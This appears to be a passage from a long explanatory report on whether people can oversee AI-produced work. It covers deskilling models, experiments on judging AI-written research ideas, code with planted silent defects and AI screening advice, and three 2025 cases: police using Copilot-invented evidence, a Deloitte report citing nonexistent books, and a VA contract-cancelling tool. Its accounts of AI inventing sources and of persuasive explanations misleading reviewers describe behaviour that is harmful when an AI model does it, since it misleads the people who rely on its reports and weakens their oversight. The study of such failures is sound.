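Recent hiring figures only partly fit the model. Catrinescu cites US payroll data on people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. By June 2026 their employment was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. But the OECD thinks AI has played only a limited part in young people's difficulties, and IBM said it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, partly to secure future senior staff. The model also implies that firms needed 17 to 31 per cent fewer seniors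 by mid-2026, but senior employment in the payroll data was flat or rising.

The model's dates depend largely on how quickly AI takes over expert work, which nobody has measured. The model also leaves out what juniors learn by using AI and being accountable for the results. If they learn a lot that way, the shortage of seniors would be smaller or come later.

### A mistake, or a cost to someone else?

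Some organisations keep too little expertise because they miscalculate. AccComp's managers didn't know what their accountants had forgotten, but could have found out by testing them. Catrinescu's manager, by contrast, is "not mistaken". In the baseline case, a team that began with ten seniors and about 14 juniors spends €367,000 a year less on staff and AI by 2035. The work it no longer delivers is worth at least €26,000. Its seniors' capacity for work that AI can't do has fallen by 41 per cent, a loss that doesn't appear in the accounts.

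The choice is harder to defend when other people bear the harm. Gan and Gan calculate that the organisation with the intermediate checker keeps a skill level of 0.57 instead of 2.46 if it pays for only 30 per cent of the damage. When the checker first fails, the organisation then detects 23 per cent of errors instead of 50 per cent. A water company may be in a similar position because it pays to repair a broken spillway, while people downstream face much of the danger.

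Other firms may also get part of the benefit when one firm maintains its workers' skills. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that firms in a competitive labour market have no reason to pay for general training, because workers can take those skills to a rival. Singh and colleagues find that firms invest less in skills when what a job teaches has little effect on whether workers choose it. When it has a large effect, a firm may involve workers more in the work to attract them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues similarly that each firm does too little verification, because its checking produces tools and precedents that help every other firm. The paper's remedies include strict liability and compulsory insurance.

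*Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) explains how insurance meant to encourage firms to keep expertise can weaken their incentive to do so. Suppose two engineering firms each promise to pay clients €50,000 for every AI error they fail to catch. The firm that kept its experts misses two errors a year and the other misses eight, so expertise saves €300,000 a year. If an insurer covers both firms for the same premium of €250,000, expertise saves nothing. The insurer can restore the reward by auditing each firm's skills and setting its premium accordingly. In Bauer's model, firms can keep part of the risk themselves, so insurance without an audit may reduce the reward for expertise without removing it.

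An organisation may keep very little skill even if it pays for all the harm. The organisation with the most informative checker pays for all of it, yet detects only 21.5 per cent of errors when the checker first fails. People living below a dam who want better odds need a rule that sets a minimum and someone who can test whether the company meets it.

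## How well do people judge AI-generated proposals?

Gan and Gan assumed the detection rates in their model, but experimenters have measured how well people judge proposals in two situations that are easy to confuse. In the first, people judge an AI-written proposal on their own, and a weak but polished one can mislead them. In the second, they get AI advice on whether to accept a proposal, which anyone may have written. Bad advice can then mislead them even if the proposal is honest and clear. The water company's board would be in both situations if it had one AI system write the dam plan and asked another whether to approve it.

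### Research ideas before and after the work

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, tested how researchers rate AI-generated ideas before anyone has tried them, which is when grant panels judge ideas. They recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle text. Some wrote research ideas, and 79 reviewed ideas without knowing which came from people and which from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel, averaging 5.64 out of 10 against 4.84 for the human ideas. They also rated the AI ideas as slightly less feasible, but the study was too small to be sure of that difference.

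In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers gave 43 specialists one idea each to carry out, chosen at random from the human and AI ones. Each specialist spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a four-page paper, which other specialists reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly further than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many of the measures.

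A panel choosing from written proposals alone would therefore have overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones. Being stricter with every application wouldn't correct this, because the AI ideas would still look better than they were. The panel could pay for a short trial before committing a full grant, but 100 hours of a specialist's time is a lot to spend on each application. The evidence comes from 43 projects in one field, used an old model, and relies on reviewers' opinions of short papers. A newer model might produce ideas that hold up better when carried out, and ratings of the proposals would then mislead the panel less.

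An idea can look more novel than it is when the reviewer hasn't read the paper it came from. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for earlier work resembling each of 50 AI-written research documents, rather than to judge how novel the documents seemed. The experts found that 24 per cent of the documents paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it, and Gupta and Pruthi checked these cases with the original papers' authors. The AI-written documents did not credit their sources, and automated plagiarism detectors were poor at catching the borrowing.

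When a panel fails to notice that a proposal repeats an existing method, the cause is missing information as much as a lack of competence. A panel member who knows the field well may still not have read the paper that describes the method, and nothing in the proposal points to it. Someone on the panel's side has to search for that paper and understand both methods well enough to see that they are the same despite the different wording. Panel members who are asked only to score novelty have no particular reason to do either.

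Reviewers' scores also vary for no obvious reason. In the first study by Si and colleagues, reviewers agreed only 56 per cent of the time on which ideas were among the best and which among the worst, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, tested whether individual scientists judge ideas consistently over time. They collected 7,938 ratings from 63 researchers at Duke University, each of whom rated seven ideas in their own field and then seven more, usually a few weeks later. Six ideas in each round came from AI. The seventh was the same human-written idea both times, but the participants did not know that an idea would be repeated.

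Agreement between the two overall ratings of the repeated idea was 0.59, where 1 means perfect agreement. The average rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could be due to chance, but individual ratings moved considerably in both directions. Zhang and colleagues put the typical error in a single rating at about 1.6 points, and calculated that only a change of more than 4.4 points would be clear evidence that one person had changed their mind. Judgements of originality were more stable than judgements of clarity. A person wrote the repeated idea, so these figures describe how scientists judge ideas in general and don't show that AI-written ones are harder to judge consistently.

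The error matters most for applications near a cut-off. Suppose a panel funds applications that score at least 7, and a reviewer would give one application an average of 6 over many fresh ratings. If the reviewer's error is 1.6 points and follows a bell curve, the application has about a 26 per cent chance of reaching 7 in any one rating. If the panel averages five such reviewers whose errors are independent, the chance falls to about 8 per cent. But averaging doesn't help with the problems that Si and colleagues and Gupta and Pruthi found, because the average will still be wrong if all five reviewers overrate AI ideas or if none of them has read the original paper.

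Zhang and colleagues also used the first round of ratings to tune the system that chose the AI ideas. Its choices seemed to improve in the second round, but the gain disappeared after they adjusted for the change in how people rated the repeated idea. Improvement was hard to show, because on average nearly three of the six AI ideas appeared in both rounds. Still, an organisation that tunes its drafting tool to its panel's past scores could mistake a more generous panel for better proposals. It could check for this by including an old proposal in each new batch.

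### Finding a fault that nothing reveals

Nobody knows for certain what score a research idea deserves. It is easier to study how well people judge programs, because researchers can plant a fault in a program and see who finds it. *Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026) used this method with the 36 people mentioned earlier, after interviews with 12 regular users of AI about how they decide when to check its work.

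The people interviewed checked more when a task was important, and less when they were in a hurry, uninterested or confident in the AI system. One began by examining its work closely and stopped after it had done well for a while. Another had cut back on checking until the AI cited an article that didn't exist, which, they said, "snapped me out of it". Some skipped checks deliberately, which can be sensible for unimportant work, while others realised only afterwards that they hadn't been paying attention. Many judged the AI's work by whether the result seemed to run, and one person said they read the code only if something wasn't working.

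People who investigate only when they see an error message have no reason to look for a fault that doesn't produce one. In one experiment, each participant completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent. In two of them, the agent's code contained a silent defect, a planted fault that passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told all participants that these checks covered only basic functions. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Running the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

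The participants fixed 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. The table shows how far their checking got.

| What the participant did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
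| Fixed it this way | 26 |

They fixed the other two without a targeted test. The largest drop was from tasks where participants made any extra check to tasks where they made a relevant one. Many people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its own code. A manager who counted every check would have concluded that oversight was working in 92 per cent of the tasks. In five tasks, participants had the evidence but didn't understand what it meant.

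The manager would have learned little more by asking participants how confident they were, because they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of the missed cases with a usable rating. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when the researchers compared each rating with that person's usual one. People also spent almost twice as long on tasks where they resolved the defect, 10.8 minutes against 5.8. They may have spent some of that time fixing the defect, so the difference doesn't prove that slower checking finds more.

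Seeing the agent fail may make people more careful for a short while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence, but it fits what the interviewees said about relaxing after the AI does well. A board that finds a mistake in one AI-written plan may read the next one closely and then go back to skimming.

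Participants resolved the defects in 28 per cent of attempts in the first round of tasks and 51 per cent in the second, after they had seen how their first three solutions did. They made extra checks about as often as before but were better at recognising the defects. The improvement may be due to practice as well as feedback, and one participant had begun to suspect a trap. The tasks were short and unimportant to the people doing them, and the defects varied greatly in difficulty. Participants resolved one defect in 8 per cent of attempts and another in 75 per cent. The overall rate of 39 per cent therefore does not show how many faults a professional code reviewer would miss.

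### AI advice with and without explanations

An organisation that receives more proposals than it can read carefully may ask AI which to reject. People often assume that this advice is safer if it comes with reasons, because the reader can check them. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 228 evaluators, 48 innovations and 3,002 screening decisions.

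The innovations were real applications to a 2024 competition on fair access to health care, run by MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that supports social ventures. The competition had received 531 applications. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an earlier version of the study by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, gives the details. Screeners had to pass or fail each application on five criteria. Three were factual, such as whether a prototype existed. The other two required judgement on whether the application was complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time.

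Screeners made some decisions without AI advice, some with a recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4 on each criterion, and some with both the recommendation and a written explanation. Each screener worked in two of these three conditions, in random order and on randomly chosen applications. They always had the full application, and a timer counted down from two and a half minutes. The AI recommended passing only 20 of the 48 applications, partly because the researchers had set a high threshold to match MIT Solve's aim of rejecting more than half.

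The table gives the results from the earlier version. For decisions made without advice, agreement means the screener reached the same verdict as an AI recommendation they hadn't seen.

| | No advice | Recommendation only | Recommendation and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Passed the application | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Passed when the AI advised passing | 78% | 88% | 88% |
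| Passed when the AI advised failing on a factual criterion | 41% | 18% | 21% |
| Passed when the AI advised failing on a matter of judgement | 76% | 56% | 45% |

Screeners who received AI advice were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI than screeners who did not. Explanations made no clear difference when the AI advised passing an application or rejecting it on factual grounds. When the AI advised rejecting an application on a matter of judgement, explanations made screeners about 12 percentage points more likely to follow the advice. Screeners working without AI advice disagreed with the AI most often in these cases.

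To find out whether deferring to the AI's advice led to good decisions, the researchers compared the screeners' decisions with more thorough ratings of the applications by outside experts. In the 2025 version, both groups with AI advice did better than the group without it, and explanations added no further improvement. In the earlier version, only the recommendations without explanations beat unaided screening. The journalist Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a revised version in which, again, only the recommendations without explanations helped. It is therefore uncertain whether explained advice is better than none, but in all three versions the explanations themselves didn't improve the quality of decisions.

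The explanations did most of their harm when the AI wrongly advised rejecting good applications. Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, says in ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox* that screeners who saw only the recommendation overruled it in 80 per cent of these cases, while those who also saw an explanation did so in 40 per cent. This would matter a great deal to a programme looking for unusual ideas, and its staff would probably never discover the mistakes, since nobody follows up the applications it turns down.

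One likely reason is that screeners can rely on an explanation instead of checking the application. A screener who sees only "fail" and disagrees has to open the application to find out what is wrong with it, whereas one who also sees a sensible paragraph of reasons may not look. GPT-4 generated that paragraph as plausible text to go with the verdict, not as a record of how the AI reached it, and could have produced a fluent case for a wrong verdict.

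Records of mouse clicks from most of the screeners offer some support for this. When the AI advised failing an application on a factual criterion and explained why, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it. Lane and colleagues interpret the extra clicking as a sign that these screeners were scrutinising the advice. But the screeners chose how much to click, so those who already disagreed with the AI may have clicked more because they were looking for evidence.

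The short time limit may also have made the explanations more influential. A grant panel with a week to decide could check the claims in an explanation. Several screeners suggested forming their own opinion before seeing the AI's, which would take longer. The measure of quality also has a weakness, because the outside experts, like the screeners, judged ideas on paper. Si and colleagues showed that such judgements can change a lot once somebody carries out the ideas.

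Current models would probably give bad advice less often than GPT-4, but they might also explain it more convincingly when they did. A newer experiment, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), found that written explanations again made people somewhat more likely to rely on AI predictions without making their decisions much more accurate, however persuasive the explanations were. It also found some early evidence that more persuasive explanations helped less, or even did harm.

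### Whose expertise helps

In the MIT Solve experiment, Lane and colleagues found that AI advice influenced experts and non-experts to much the same degree. The one exception they report is that advice to pass an application, when it came with an explanation, raised the pass rate mainly among non-experts.

How much this result counts against in-house expertise depends on who counted as an expert. The 72 experts were MIT Solve's own staff and people connected with it, such as reviewers, and the 156 others were students. The experts knew how the competition worked and what its criteria were, but many may have known little about the medical device or health service they were judging. The experiment therefore tested screening experience more than technical knowledge of a proposal. It could also have missed a real difference between the groups, since it failed to detect one but did not show that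 they behaved alike.

Experiments found that knowledge mattered more when they measured knowledge specific to the task. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care doctors and lay people diagnosed skin conditions from images. Some saw only an AI prediction, and others also saw a written explanation. When the AI was right, explained predictions raised lay people's accuracy by 13.4 per cent. When the AI was wrong, explained predictions lowered their accuracy by 21.1 per cent, compared with 14.6 per cent for predictions alone. If these figures are percentage points, explained advice helps lay people overall only when the AI is right more than about 61 per cent of the time. A board that can't judge the AI's work may be unable to tell whether the AI is right that often.

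The doctors were much better than lay people at resisting explanations that conflicted with their own judgement. Explanations did not make the doctors significantly more accurate than predictions alone did, but their confidence became a better guide to whether they were right. This can help an overseer decide when to ask for a second opinion. In lay people, explanations often raised confidence in wrong answers. This suggests that explanations are more useful to people who already know enough to spot their flaws.

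The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* show a similar pattern with work that AI produced. Those who called themselves beginners in Python resolved 17 per cent of the silent defects, compared with 39 per cent for intermediate programmers and 57 per cent for advanced ones. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the percentages are imprecise, but the trend is probably not due to chance. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This is some evidence against Lane and colleagues' suggestion that people need a separate "AI interaction expertise", skill at questioning AI's output and using it well. Such a skill may exist, but using AI agents a lot doesn't seem to be enough to acquire it.

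Even the advanced programmers missed more than 40% of the defects, so hiring people who know the subject isn't enough if they don't run the right test. AI advice may also add little for people who know the subject well. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI-generated lists of possible diagnoses for rare blood disorders helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. The less experienced doctors gained much less when the AI's answers were biased, and having the AI reason at greater length didn't fix this. A hospital that saw only the average improvement might conclude that it could manage with fewer specialists, although specialists are the most likely to notice when the AI's list is wrong.

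## Which decisions went wrong because AI-written material was not checked?

In three cases from 2025, official inquiries, released emails and leaked code show what the overseers read and what they missed, although nobody has a full list of the errors, as they would in an experiment that planted them. A British police force told a safety committee about a football match that never took place. An Australian government department accepted a report that cited books that do not exist. In the United States, a government programmer used AI to pick out contracts to cancel at the department that runs veterans' hospitals.

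### A match that never took place

The Birmingham club Aston Villa was due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. Three weeks earlier the city's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the council on crowd safety, decided that no Maccabi fans should attend. The council was responsible for the decision because it issues the stadium's safety certificate. But *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a parliamentary inquiry by the Home Affairs Committee, found that West Midlands Police had done the most to bring it about.

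The police at first planned for visiting fans, but changed their minds after looking into violence around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. An officer spoke to Dutch commanders by video on 1 October and later threw away the handwritten notes. The police briefed the group orally on 7 October, and its chair asked for a clearer rationale. The gold commander, the senior officer in charge of the operation, replied by letter on 10 October. After another oral briefing on 16 October, the group decided on the ban. The decision drew heavy criticism, so the chair asked the police for a "robust" written report, which the chair said would be the basis for a fresh look on 24 October.

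That report stated that Maccabi's last match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, the chief inspector of constabulary, Cooke (2026), reported that a police interviewee attributed the claim to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, had twice denied to Parliament that AI was the source, and corrected this in a letter on 12 January 2026. The committee accepted that nobody had told Guildford about the search before the second denial.

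Cooke listed seven other inaccuracies in the report. For example, the report said 5,000 Dutch officers were deployed, but Dutch commanders told the inspectors the number was 1,200. It also said Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river, but the Dutch police knew of one person in the water, a Maccabi fan. Cooke linked only the West Ham match to AI, but the committee saw confidential evidence that Copilot had also produced some of the claims about Amsterdam.

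The invented match can't have caused the original ban, because the 24 October report containing it arrived eight days later. Cooke found that the group made its decision at the two oral briefings, that the first was not materially inaccurate, and that the second did not repeat the errors in the gold commander's letter. The IOPC, which investigates police conduct, stated in August 2026 that the report "underpinned" the ban, which can't be true of the original decision, though the report may have helped to keep the ban in place.

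AI could have influenced the original decision through the letter, which reached the chair six days earlier. The committee traced some of the letter's questionable information to an AI search. Cooke adds that the commanders would have had the errors in mind when they settled on their recommendation. But neither inquiry shows that the group would have decided differently with accurate evidence. Both accepted that the match was high-risk, and Cooke thought the police had argued so emphatically that members had little choice but to agree.

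The force's intelligence staff should have caught the errors, but some of the material bypassed them, and the officer responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. Anyone in the safety group could have looked up West Ham's results. Checking the account of Amsterdam would have taken longer, but official Dutch reports were available and the police had already reviewed them. The elected police and crime commissioner quoted one of these reports at length to Parliament in December, but still expressed satisfaction with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence. Similarly, some of the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* produced evidence of a defect and failed to recognise it.

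The group could not have looked up everything it needed. In September the police had received intelligence about calls for local people to "arm themselves" before the match, but their evidence to the group concentrated on the danger from Maccabi fans. Judging whether the police could have managed the risk by keeping visiting fans apart from everyone else required someone who knew football policing, preferably from outside the force recommending the ban. The group also lacked independence, because some of its members were councillors who had campaigned against the match.

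Guildford, the former chief constable, has since retired. The IOPC is investigating him, three officers and a staff member, who allegedly found inaccurate information through AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The committee wanted the government to bar elected politicians from safety groups and to consider how much challenge the groups can provide with the resources they have. The government's reply in April 2026, summarised in Beyond the Vote's *4th Special Report* (2026), promised to explore stronger guidance.

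### Books that nobody wrote

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review its Targeted Compliance Framework, the system that penalises jobseekers who don't meet the conditions of their benefits. For about A$440,000, Deloitte was to compare the system's computer code with the law and the department's policy, and recommend improvements.

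DEWR had agreed that Deloitte could use a tool based on ChatGPT to analyse the code. In a letter released as the Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084*, Deloitte disclosed that its staff had also used AI, shortly before issuing the work, to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. Deloitte's reviewers corrected some of the resulting errors but missed others.

The report cited a book attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford on six pages, with page numbers each time, but the book does not exist. A second book attributed to Crawford and an article attributed to another scholar, Carolyn Adams, do not exist either. The report also quoted a judge, whose name it misspelt, from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs.

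A DEWR official checked the references before the department accepted the report. Emails in DEWR's *Documents Released Under FOI* show that on 1 July 2025, three days before delivery, the official sent Deloitte a list of broken links in 11 footnotes. The invented books had no links, so this check could not expose them. The timetable gave the department until the end of 2 July to send further comments.

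Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, spotted the false references, according to *Deloitte to Repay Final Instalment Over AI Errors*, a news summary. The *Australian Financial Review* questioned the department on 22 August, and Deloitte replied the same day that the errors affected only the footnotes and reference list. Five days later the newspaper asked about the invented words attributed to the judge, and in September Deloitte admitted it had also had to revise its summary of the case. It maintained throughout that its findings and recommendations were unaffected.

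DEWR checked each reference, marking some "unable to find" and others as non-existent. It still missed an error, marking as accurate two references that put the same article, by the welfare law scholar Terry Carney, in different law journals.

In its corrections, Deloitte replaced all six references to the invented book with one real chapter by Crawford and two co-authors but gave no page numbers, so a reader can't easily tell whether the chapter supports each of the six claims. The newspaper had also asked whether another article by Carney, which was real but cited under a false title, supported the recommendation Deloitte attached to it. Deloitte called the conflict "largely academic in nature". Settling it would require someone who understands both welfare law and software design.

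A second release, DEWR's *Documents released under FOI*, shows that on 8 September a deputy secretary complained that Deloitte had never told the department that AI had caused the errors, and demanded that the firm repay the final instalment of A$97,587, about 22 per cent of the fee. Deloitte repaid it. In an October letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that it had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes.

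The news site Region noted that the department published a corrected report on 3 October, the Friday before a long weekend, with more than a dozen errors removed. The department replaced that version on 3 February 2026, and the notice on DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) mentions "identified corrections" without listing them. Deloitte's chief risk officer had overseen the first round of corrections, but that review seems to have missed something. *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025) reports that in December the partner responsible was leaving the firm and the Department of Finance was checking Deloitte's work for the rest of the public service.

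The critics found faults mainly in the references, which outsiders could check. These faults do not show that Deloitte was wrong about the compliance system. To test that, someone would have to repeat part of the comparison between the code and the law.

### Hospital contracts marked for cancellation

In Birmingham and Canberra, people drafted the proposals and AI supplied supporting material, but at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), AI proposed the decisions.

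In February 2025 President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had about 76,000 contracts, so its staff would have had to review more than 2,500 a day. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of health care or government, joined the cost-cutting office DOGE on 17 March. By the next day he had written the first version of an AI tool to review the contracts. ProPublica (2025) obtained the code and a list of more than 2,000 contracts that the tool had labelled "MUNCHABLE", meaning suitable for cancellation.

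The tool gave an older OpenAI model the first 10,000 characters of each contract, roughly 2,500 words. The model first extracted details such as the contract's value. In a second pass, it classified the contract as munchable or not, based mainly on whether the contract directly supported patient care and whether VA staff could do the work. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000.

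In a separate analysis of the tool's instructions, ProPublica described a contract for maintaining ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients safely. The model had filled in every field as "not found" and still recommended cancelling the contract. It also marked internet services for cancellation because they were several steps removed from patient care. Lavingia had added clarifications to the instructions after earlier mistakes, but they all dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag, not ones it had flagged wrongly.

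Lavingia passed the list to VA employees and said nobody cancelled a contract without human review. The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, told PropublicA that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed contracts several times before cancelling them, and called the exercise a "commonsense precedent".

The evidence on the quality of this review is mixed. Employees said that in an earlier round of cancellations, before Lavingia arrived, they sometimes had only hours to defend a contract. An email from that period limited each justification to 255 characters. A later report by the VA's inspector general, described in *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews* (Heckman, 2026), found that staff had worked under strict deadlines but had generally followed the rules for ending contracts. Those rules let the government end a contract when it considers this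 in its interest, so staff could follow them and still cancel something a hospital needed.

The inspector general examined 2,210 contract actions, which include orders placed under larger contracts. *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year* (Mordowanec, 2026) reports that the VA ended 435 of them and kept or reinstated the other 1,775. These were not necessarily the contracts that the AI tool had flagged. If most of them were, VA staff rejected about four in five of the tool's proposals, so they were not simply approving what it proposed. The inspector general valued the cancelled contracts at $1.1 billion. The department had first reported $120.9 billion, according to *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (Oliverio, 2026). No evidence links that discrepancy to the contract values that the AI tool misread, which Lavingia said VA staff had corrected.

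ProPublica found at least two dozen contracts that the tool had flagged and the VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene sequencer used in cancer research. This doesn't prove that staff cancelled them because of the tool, and officials said the terminations had no negative impact. Staff could have disproved the tool's claim that ceiling lifts were inessential by reading the contract, which describes them as critical safety devices. Other claims were harder to judge, such as the claim that VA staff could easily take over the work in more than 500 of the flagged contracts during a hiring freeze. A hospital manager would know whether anyone was available to do it, but would need the time and standing to object.

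DOGE dismissed Lavingia after he gave a magazine interview about the work. In June 2025, two senators asked the inspector general to investigate. When ProPublica published its findings, the VA would not say whether it would keep using the tool.

### Failing to look and failing to understand

A reviewer lacks diligence if they could have recognised an error but never made the check that would reveal it, and lacks expertise if they would still see nothing wrong after reading the relevant passage or making the check. We can tell the two apart by asking whether a careful outsider would find the error if given the document, a search engine and plenty of time. Each of the three cases raises some questions that this outsider could answer and some that they could not.

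| Claim | How to test it | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in 2023 | Look up West Ham's results | None |
| Fans threw people into the river | Read the official Dutch reports | Little |
| Only a full ban would be safe | Compare other ways to police the match | Football policing |
| Crawford wrote the cited book | Search a library catalogue | None |
| Carney's article supports the recommendation | Read the article and the recommendation | Welfare law and software design |
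| About 1,100 contracts are worth $34 million each | Look in a public database | None |
| The lift contract is inessential | Read the whole contract | Little |
| VA staff could take over the work | Ask what people and skills each hospital has | Hospital management |

The errors that embarrassed the police and Deloitte could have been caught with little or no special knowledge. Deloitte's final report had 141 numbered footnotes. At five minutes each, a junior employee could have looked them all up in about 12 hours, and the wages would have been small compared with the A$440,000 fee. Hiring a welfare lawyer to check whether the cited books existed would have wasted money. In Birmingham, the force already had intelligence staff who could have checked the report, so it needed a rule against bypassing them.

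Both cases are therefore better evidence of a lack of diligence than of a lack of expertise. In the rail franchise case, by contrast, officials misread results they already had. The VA case is less clear, because nobody outside the department can see why staff approved each cancellation. Some may not have known enough about the service, while others may not have had time to use what they knew.

Expertise still helps reviewers decide what to check. The DEWR official tested the links, while someone who knew the scholars' work might have been suspicious of a book they had never heard of. A reviewer without that knowledge has to check everything, and will probably stop early if the first few checks find no errors.

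The cases also don't prove that AI's errors changed the final outcomes. The Birmingham group might have banned the fans anyway, Deloitte's findings may be sound, and the VA was cancelling contracts before the tool existed. The clearest bad decision is DEWR's acceptance of Deloitte's report, because the department later concluded that the report did not merit the final payment.

### Errors that never become public

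Outsiders can easily discover that a book was invented, and the mistake is hard to defend. A bad judgement about a spillway or a hospital's staffing is much harder to expose, so public cases are a biased sample of what goes wrong.

Suppose that 100 AI-assisted reports each contain one serious error. In 50 the error is an invented source, and in the other 50 it is a technical misjudgement that only a specialist would notice. If outsiders expose 20 per cent of the invented sources and 2 per cent of the misjudgements, the public will hear of ten invented sources and one misjudgement. Lack of diligence will then seem to explain 91 per cent of the failures, although it explains only half. These figures are hypothetical and nobody knows the real ones, but the publicly known cases probably overstate the share of failures caused by a lack of diligence.

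Misjudgements are sometimes discovered, as in the rail franchise, where a losing bidder went to court. Most proposals have no opponent who would challenge them like this. By the time a bad dam plan does visible harm, it may be impossible to establish whether an AI system wrote the sentence that led to it.

People also have to find out that AI was involved. West Midlands Police denied it twice. Deloitte attributed the errors to AI only after a journalist had asked about them. According to the GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, the VA had not disclosed how large a part AI played in choosing contracts. ProPublica had to get the list from a source. All three cases were unusually likely to attract attention, because they involved a politically charged football match, a welfare system that academics were already studying, and DOGE. A private company's internal plan would rarely get that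 much scrutiny.

Publicity can also exaggerate AI's role. The West Ham match became famous, but it was only one of eight inaccuracies that Cooke listed, and at least one other, the figure of 5,000 officers, was what the chief constable called a "professional assumption". Consultants made mistakes before they used AI too, but a wrong date in a footnote seldom makes the news unless AI may have generated it.

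No one can calculate a failure rate from these cases either, because reviewers who catch an error usually correct it without telling the public. Some of the 1,775 contract actions that the VA kept may be examples of such corrections. The Australian Department of Finance's check of Deloitte's other government work could provide better evidence, since it should include reports that nobody has complained about. But if its staff only look up the references, they will again find only errors that people can spot without expertise.

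## Where does AI already produce more than the responsible experts can judge?

Staff at the US Department of Veterans Affairs had to get through 76,000 contracts to meet a president's deadline. Research funders and scientific conferences now face a similar overload every year, and AI developers create one for themselves. Even if their experts know as much as they ever did, a panel with time to read 100 applications properly can't read 157 with the same care.

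Applications to 12 research funders grew by an average of 57 per cent between 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and 2025. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) takes the figure from an analysis by Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon. Applications also got better. The share that funders found too weak to consider further fell from 20 per cent in 2018 to 5 per cent in 2025. This makes a panel's work harder, because weak applications are the quickest to reject. At those rates, a panel that once had 80 serious contenders among 100 applications would now have about 149 among 157.

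Rees and Wilsdon expect reviewers will have to make largely arbitrary choices between good applications. The projects may not have improved as much as the applications, since Si and colleagues found that AI-generated ideas looked better on paper than after somebody carried them out.

### Grant applications

Applications to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, have risen by more than 80 per cent over seven years while the number of grants it funds has halved, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI to smooth peer review*. If both figures cover the same schemes, an applicant's chance of success has fallen by about 72 per cent, for example from 30 per cent to just over 8 per cent.

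UKRI began adopting eight measures in October 2026. Some, such as limits on popular schemes and a shift towards larger, longer grants, should reduce the number of applications. Others change who assesses them. UKRI's own staff will test rejecting some applications at the start, and more schemes will have applicants assess one another's proposals. For higher-risk awards, UKRI will check applicants in person, for instance by interview. It also wants to at least halve processing times by 2031, although it has more applications to judge.

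UKRI is more cautious about letting AI do the assessing. It will start by comparing an AI system's conclusions on past applications with the panels' decisions, so nobody can lose a grant because of the trial. But the trial treats the panels' decisions as correct, so an AI system could score well by repeating their mistakes. Open University's *KMi nets £106k UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat* describes a UKRI-funded project that will test AI in several roles, including picking out weak proposals, acting as a third reviewer and combining the reviewers' opinions.

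CRANE (2026), a UKRI-supported network that funds cyber security research, had already gone further. In June it invited proposals for up to about £580,000 in funding, enough for 11 of its largest grants, and allowed each member to lead only one proposal. Applications closed on 31 July, and the award panel was due to meet in early September. CRANE warned applicants that it might use AI in the initial assessment, and promised that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that the panel would make the final ranking decisions.

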